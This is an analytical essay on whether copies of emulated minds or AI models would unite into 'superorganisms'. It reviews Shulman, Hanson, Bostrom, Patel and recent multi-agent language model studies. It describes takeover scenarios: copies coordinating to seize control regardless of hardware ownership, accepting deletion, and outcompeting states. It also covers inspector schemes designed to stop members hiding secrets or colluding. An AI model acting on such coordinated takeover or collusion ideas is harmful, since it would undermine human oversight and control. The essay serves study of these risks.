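Copies of one person would begin with the same memories and aims, so they might take control by acting together, regardless of who owned the chips they ran on. In 2010 Shulman argued that competition would favour copies that put their group before their own lives, and that such groups might join to form a single world authority. Hanson replied that emulation would probably lead to organisations only somewhat larger than today's.

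### Copies that accept deletion

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Shulman compared such groups to insect colonies and multicellular organisms in an Oxford talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

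Members of a superorganism would accept deletion as part of ordinary work, while copies that wanted to go on living would try to escape it. Accepting deletion could raise output, because people work much better when they are not tired, bored or distracted. A superorganism would save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it worked best. For each short task, it would run a copy of that state, then delete the copy and give the hardware to a fresh one. If a task required special knowledge, one copy would learn it first and the group would save a new state to copy from. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

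The group could also experiment on itself by training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keeping the best as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. It could use the same method to test software changes that imitate drugs, surgery or genetic differences. Most of these changes would leave the copies ill or impaired, but a few might help. Some improvements would work only on copies of one person, so rival groups could not use them.

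Such experiments depend on cheap emulations. Running 1,000 copies for 100 hours each would cost $4 billion at $40,000 an hour, the central estimate for present hardware, and $2 million at $20 an hour.

Deleting members would keep the group loyal as well as productive. Before copying a saved state, the group would test it in staged situations and examine its software for signs of disloyalty. Members would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before new experiences could change their values. The group could then run any number of workers with the same known motives.

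Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would let their copies accept being deleted. He cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who thinks memories and character are what matter might see deleting a day-old copy as no worse than forgetting a day. Others might value their own lives but give them up for a cause, as soldiers do, particularly if another copy would continue their work.

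The survey is weak evidence, because the machine leaves nobody behind to object, whereas a copy facing deletion knows that its siblings will live on and it won't. But most people don't have to accept the scheme. A few skilled volunteers would be enough if their copies could do most of the work.

### Competition between groups and states

Shulman expects even a modest advantage in output to let superorganisms dominate an unregulated market, because wages in Hanson's economic model barely cover the cost of hardware. Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from inventing better emulations. Their members would choose not to make extra copies that reduced the group's profits, while an ordinary developer would need the courts to prevent piracy.

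How quickly they took over would depend on the size of their advantage. Suppose superorganisms start with 1% of all hardware, and each month the ratio of their hardware to everyone else's grows in line with their relative productivity:

| Superorganisms' productivity relative to rivals | Months until they have half of all hardware |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 48 |
| 1.5 times | 11 |
| 3 times | 4 |

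Hanson expects the age of emulations to last at most two years. Even after that long, a 10% advantage would give superorganisms only 9% of the hardware. A threefold advantage would let them dominate within months. These figures cover all superorganisms together, so even if they replaced everyone else, there could still be many of them competing with each other.

A government might forbid emulations from forming superorganisms. Shulman doubts that such bans would last, because a country that allowed superorganisms could grow much faster. If economies doubled every few weeks, that country could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their bans to prevent this, or keep them and lose a war to that country.

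He also thinks superorganisms would be more willing to fight. In his example, each of two powers could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would be deterred by a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members from saved states. To grow from 10% of its former size back to 100%, it would need:

log₂(100 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.3 doublings

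If it doubled every month, it would recover in a little over three months. A human population growing by 1% a year would take more than 230 years.

This recovery time assumes that the superorganism could rebuild its hardware equally fast. Retaliation would kill emulations by destroying data centres, and would probably hit power stations and chip factories too. The world's stock of AI chips is projected to double about every ten months between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. At that rate, 3.3 doublings would take 2.7 years, even with every factory intact. Shulman expects the winner to use the spoils of war, but there would be few if its strike had completely destroyed the enemy.

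Backups would also make ordinary emulations less afraid of war. An emulation with a recent backup in a safe place might expect to lose only a few weeks of memories if it were killed. The extra danger of war would then come from backups in general, so superorganisms might not be much more aggressive than other emulations.

### Joint inspection teams

A single superorganism would not have to defeat all the others to end competition. Shulman describes how several that distrusted one another could enforce a treaty, for example a ban on dangerous weapons. Each would contribute copies to joint teams that inspected every member's territory:

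- The team would run inside a program whose code anyone could read and which protected the inspectors from tampering.
- Every inspector would see the same information and could raise an alarm independently.
- Messages would be short and public, so that inspectors could not hide secrets in them.
- The team would regularly return to a saved state, so that its members forgot any military secrets they had seen.

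Shulman imagines assigning one inspector to each resident who isn't an inspector. That would take half of all the hardware if everyone ran at the same speed. Less intensive monitoring would need far less. If five superorganisms each supplied one member to every inspection team, and each team watched 100 residents, inspectors would make up about 5% of the population.

Teams would have to allow for a whole superorganism turning traitor at once. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a classical result about groups in which every member can message every other. An algorithm can guarantee agreement among N members, B of whom misbehave, only if:

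N ≥ 3B + 1

If a team were drawn equally from three superorganisms and all the copies from one defected, N would be exactly 3B and the team would not meet this condition. Drawing equally from four superorganisms would be enough. Shulman's public messages would make agreement easier, since a traitor could not tell different members different things. A single inspector could also raise an alarm without anyone else's agreement.

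Inspectors who were reset each day would forget what they had seen, so they could not notice a violation that developed over months unless they kept records. Those records might leak. The inspectors would also have to trust the hardware they ran on.

If these arrangements covered the whole world, the result would be a singleton, an order with one decision-making agency at the top. Shulman argues that a bad government could then become permanent, because it could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal person and replace them before they developed doubts. But he argues that the same methods could also protect a liberal constitution and end destructive competition in which groups make ever riskier changes to their own minds to avoid falling behind.

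He warns that competition might produce inhuman values before a singleton forms. He therefore recommends choosing and testing the earliest emulations carefully, so that any superorganisms descended from them are more likely to be benevolent.

### Hanson's reply

In his response on Overcoming Bias, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson observes that successful groups often enforce shared values on a small scale but much less on a large one. A person's values are more consistent than a family's, and the members of a firm usually have more in common than the citizens of a nation. As parts of a large group adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and detecting and correcting this could take a lot of resources. Hanson also doubts that values can easily be separated from the rest of a mind, like a small file that every member could share.

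History supports the general pattern, but no past organisation could restart its members from a tested state. The human body is some evidence that very large groups of copies can cooperate. It contains trillions of cells with almost the same genes, and most of them work for the body instead of reproducing without limit. But bodies have to suppress cancers constantly, and no organism has grown large enough to replace all the others.

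Hanson's stronger objection is that if every worker were a brief copy of one central mind, the group would lose most of what its workers learned. There may be no easy way to combine an emulation that has spent ten years designing bridges with another that has spent ten years practising patent law. The best all-round mind might also be much worse at each job than a specialist.

Shulman's scheme could partly avoid this by saving a new state after each period of training, so that a superorganism could keep a library of specialists. But a specialist's loyalties could change during ten years of training, which is what frequent deletion was meant to prevent. The group would need tests that could detect disloyalty in people who had become quite different from one another.

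Low-fidelity emulations with frozen connections would lose little from frequent resets, but they could never become specialists.

Hanson also expects extreme loyalty to have a drawback. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might make them less mentally agile. He doesn't estimate the size of this loss. It might be small if employers could find a few naturally loyal people and copy them without altering their minds.

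Hanson thinks emulations could get most of the gains from copying through ordinary property rights and contracts. Before making a copy, an emulation could agree how long the copy would run and what resources it would have. The copy would remember making the agreement. Keeping it would require some willingness to accept death, but much less devotion than a superorganism would require. Emulations would need property law anyway to protect themselves from other people's copies, and extending it to copies of the same person would take little extra effort.

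If Hanson is right, superorganisms would have a much smaller advantage over their rivals. Shulman's severalfold gain comes largely from short-lived copies, which Hanson expects ordinary emulations to use as well. If contracts reduced the superorganisms' remaining advantage from threefold to 10%, the takeover in the table would take four years instead of four months.

Contracts work only if someone enforces them. As in Shulman's eviction example, a copy might resist enforcement, and the police sent to stop it would probably be emulations too. Hanson also says little about states, which have no higher court to enforce their agreements. He accepts that coordination can bring huge gains in war but questions how much it depends on shared values.

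Hanson concludes that Shulman has shown, at most, that organisations would be somewhat larger. For example, all the workers in one occupation might be copies of the same highly trained emulation, and so would coordinate a little better. He sees no particular reason for this to produce much more coordination on larger scales.

Neither argument includes the figures needed to settle how large a group would become. Shulman describes the benefits of unity without estimating how hard it would be to maintain, and Hanson doesn't say at what size the drawbacks he lists would stop a group from growing. Hanson's limits on the size of a single group also don't rule out Shulman's treaty, which could unite many groups of moderate size.

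### Singletons and evolution

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order in which an agency at the top can prevent threats to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. That agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a machine that enforces a few basic rules, or even a moral code that everyone follows because others reward them for doing so. The people within a singleton could have very different goals, so a world united by treaty would not need to think as one mind to qualify.

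Bostrom thinks a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, will probably form eventually. He points to the growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nations and international organisations. But political units also break up, which weakens this evidence. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonies became independent. Bostrom also notes that reliable lie detection would help a singleton to form, while encryption could help people resist central control.

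One reason to want a singleton is that competition might otherwise eliminate much of what people value. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes emulations that buy more and more of their mental abilities from specialist suppliers, perhaps starting with a module for arithmetic and ending with one that runs their personal lives. Those that kept a complete human mind would be less efficient. The economy could become rich and complex with nobody conscious in it. In a second scenario the workers remain conscious, but humour, love and play disappear because they do not raise output.

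Bostrom argues only that evolution does not guarantee a good result, not that either outcome is likely. Human-sized bundles of abilities might be the most efficient, for instance, if modules from different minds worked badly together.

A country that tried to prevent these outcomes alone could fall behind. Suppose its economy starts level with a rival's, and the rival doubles every month. The country spends a tenth of its investment on protecting less efficient ways of life, so it grows at only 90% of the rival's rate. After two years, its size relative to the rival's would be:

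2^(0.9 × 24) ÷ 2^24 ≈ 0.19

The country's economy would be less than a fifth as large as its rival's. If the rival grew by 4% a year instead, the same policy would leave the country less than 1% behind after two years. The case for a singleton is therefore more urgent if growth is as fast as Hanson expects, because countries would have very little time to negotiate.

A singleton could protect less efficient people because it would have no rivals. But the lack of rivals would also remove the usual checks on bad government, since nobody could flee to another state, copy a better system from abroad or count on a competitor to overtake the regime. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent.

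### Merging minds

Copies could become more united by merging. This might also answer Hanson's objection about specialists, because a merged mind could use everything its members had learned separately. Sotala and Valpola base their proposal in *Coalescing Minds* (2012) on the human brain. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres join its two halves, and cutting them leaves two minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. They suggest that joining two brains with a similar number of connections could turn two minds into one.

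Joining the brains of living people would require vastly more connections than existing implants provide. One array that let a patient control a robotic hand had 96 electrodes. Emulated brains would be much easier to connect, since joining neurons in two of them might be no different from joining two neurons in the same brain.

The equipment could be cheap. If 250 million fibres each carried one spike per second as a 64-bit message, they would need:

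250 million × 64 bits = 16 gigabits per second

A link of 16 gigabits per second between two emulated brains would cost $160 at the networking price Andregg gave in 2023, $10 per gigabit per second. Learning to use the link would be harder, because each brain would have to discover what the other's signals meant. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain to take at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an artificial extension. Recent copies of one person might learn faster because their brains would be wired almost identically, but they would also have the least to learn from each other.

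A merged economist and physicist might notice a connection between their fields that neither could have seen alone. Merging could also stop members from leaving the hard work to others, because they would no longer have separate interests. But people can be wrong about how much they agree. Two communists might merge and then discover that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Each time a group merged with an outsider, it would also risk taking in a mind that an enemy had prepared with a hidden flaw.

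The speed of light would limit the size of a merged mind. Suppose its parts had to exchange signals within 10 milliseconds of experienced time. If the mind ran at human speed, light could travel 3,000 kilometres in that interval, but if it ran at 1,000 times human speed, light could travel only 3 kilometres. The parts of a fast mind that covered the whole planet would have to do most of their thinking separately.

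Sotala and Valpola suggest that competition could favour people who do not mind losing their separate identities. At the extreme, groups might share nearly all their memories and differ only in their ultimate goals. This would require people to exchange knowledge without exchanging values. If Hanson is right that the two are hard to separate, merging would either change the members' goals or leave much of their knowledge unshared.

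### Firms staffed by copies

Existing organisations are small compared with the world. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2 million workers, less than 0.1% of the global workforce. India, the most populous state, has under a fifth of the world's people. The important question is whether the obstacles to larger organisations would remain if workers were copies.

*What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that a company staffed entirely by copies of one AI would avoid many of the coordination problems of human companies. A human chief executive sees only a tiny part of a large company, and employees may pursue their own interests. In Patel's imagined company, the copies share the chief executive's aims, and a central copy absorbs what the others learn. The company can also copy successful teams whole, whereas today's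 companies struggle to reproduce their own culture.

Patel applies the economist Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because organising work internally can cost less than arranging every task through the market. If copying makes internal organisation cheaper, companies should grow. Patel doubts that one company would inevitably absorb the whole economy, because a company needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are working, and one that grew too large could lose this feedback from the market. He is 25% sure that his account is roughly right, and says it is not about emulations of people.

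Copying could also make it cheaper for separate companies to deal with one another. If copies of the same lawyer represented both sides, they might trust each other and settle quickly. Coase's theory therefore predicts larger companies only if copying reduces costs within companies more than costs between them.

Comparisons with evolution are similarly inconclusive. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that AI will almost certainly not become a single titanic mind, citing earlier major transitions in evolution. Shulman used insect colonies and many-celled bodies to argue for greater unity. Both live in ecosystems with many competing species, partly because one species' success creates opportunities for others. Hanson expects similar diversity among clans in different occupations. This diversity might not last if one clan became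 better than the rest at everything.

### How copies of language models behave

Researchers can already run many copies of one language model and test whether they work together. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each copy in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a random starting number from 0 to 50. The group then had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers, and no copy had any reason to prefer a particular number. Even without saboteurs, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs.

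The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller. Just mentioning that saboteurs might be present reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Success also fell with group size, from 46.6% for groups of 4 to 33.3% for groups of 16. Most failures happened because the group ran out of time.

This supports Hanson's claim that shared aims do not guarantee coordination. But both models were small, and a better procedure might solve much of the problem. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* points out that suitable algorithms can guarantee agreement in conditions where models that rely on written instructions fail. Communication also matters. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), most groups of open models could not agree without communication across the whole group, and local communication alone often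 did not help.

More capable models may be able to agree in larger groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes earlier work by De Marzo, Castellano and García, who showed models the opinions of their peers. The probability that a model chose a given opinion followed this formula:

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of peers who hold the opinion minus the share who do not, and β measures how strongly the majority influences the model. If 60% hold an opinion, m is 0.2. The next model then has about a 65% chance of choosing that opinion if β is 1.5, so the majority grows, but only a 55% chance if β is 0.5, so the majority shrinks. A group can reach a lasting consensus only if β is above 1.

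For one version of Llama 3, β fell below this level in groups of more than about 50. More capable models could still agree in groups of around 1,000, the largest tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the limit to perception, because the majority's influence weakens as the number of peers grows. If so, better models or better ways of summarising opinions might let much larger groups agree.

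A superorganism made up of copies could agree on false claims, because copies with the same blind spots would be poor at correcting one another. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents, based on measurements of eight models. With four of the models, the population similarly adopted false claims with confidence.

Other experiments test whether models cooperate when each would score higher by being selfish. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a 20-round game. In each round, a player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally between the two players. A player got back 0.8 points for each point contributed, but both did better if both contributed everything than if neither contributed.

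The researchers told some models that they were playing against themselves. This reduced average contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points per round, depending on the model, when both players were instructed to put the common good first, and increased them by 2.0 to 3.3 points when both were instructed to be selfish. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasons, most of the differences were below one point. In all these games the models were actually playing against a different model, so the results show how they responded to being told they faced a copy, not how well copies cooperate.

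Thinking for longer can also make a model less cooperative, so a mind is evidently not cooperative just because it is easy to copy. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials of a one-round game for groups of four. Asking it to reconsider its first decision reduced cooperation by 57.7%. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation also varies between AI companies and between generations of models.

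### From AI copies to emulated people

Emulated people would differ from these models in ways that could make them either more or less united:

| | Copies of language models in these studies | Copies of a person | Likely effect on unity among emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Rely on short written histories | Share a lifetime of memories | Greater |
| Basic coordination | Often fail at simple tasks | Could use human skills and procedures | Greater |
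| Learning | Connections stay fixed | Experience changes the brain | Less over time |
| Motives | Change with a few words of instruction | Come from a human character | Harder for an owner to control |
| Deletion | Has no cost in the games | Many would fear it | Less, unless selected to accept it |

The language model results are therefore poor evidence that emulations would fail to agree. Sixteen copies of a competent adult could agree on a number in minutes, perhaps by taking the lowest one. They could also use private memories to recognise one another and predict how the others would respond to an offer.

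The experiments provide much less evidence about long-term loyalty. A language model with fixed connections cannot gradually become a different person, as an emulation could after years in a separate job. The games also don't give a copy the chance to save its life by betraying the others, a temptation that members of a superorganism would have to resist every day.

AI researchers could study part of this problem before emulations exist. They could copy a model that keeps learning, give the copies different work for several months, and then test whether they still cooperated when their interests conflicted. They could also reset some copies regularly, compare them with the rest, and measure how much useful learning the resets destroyed. These experiments would measure the trade-off between loyalty and specialisation in AI, but would not show how a human mind would respond to the prospect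 of deletion.
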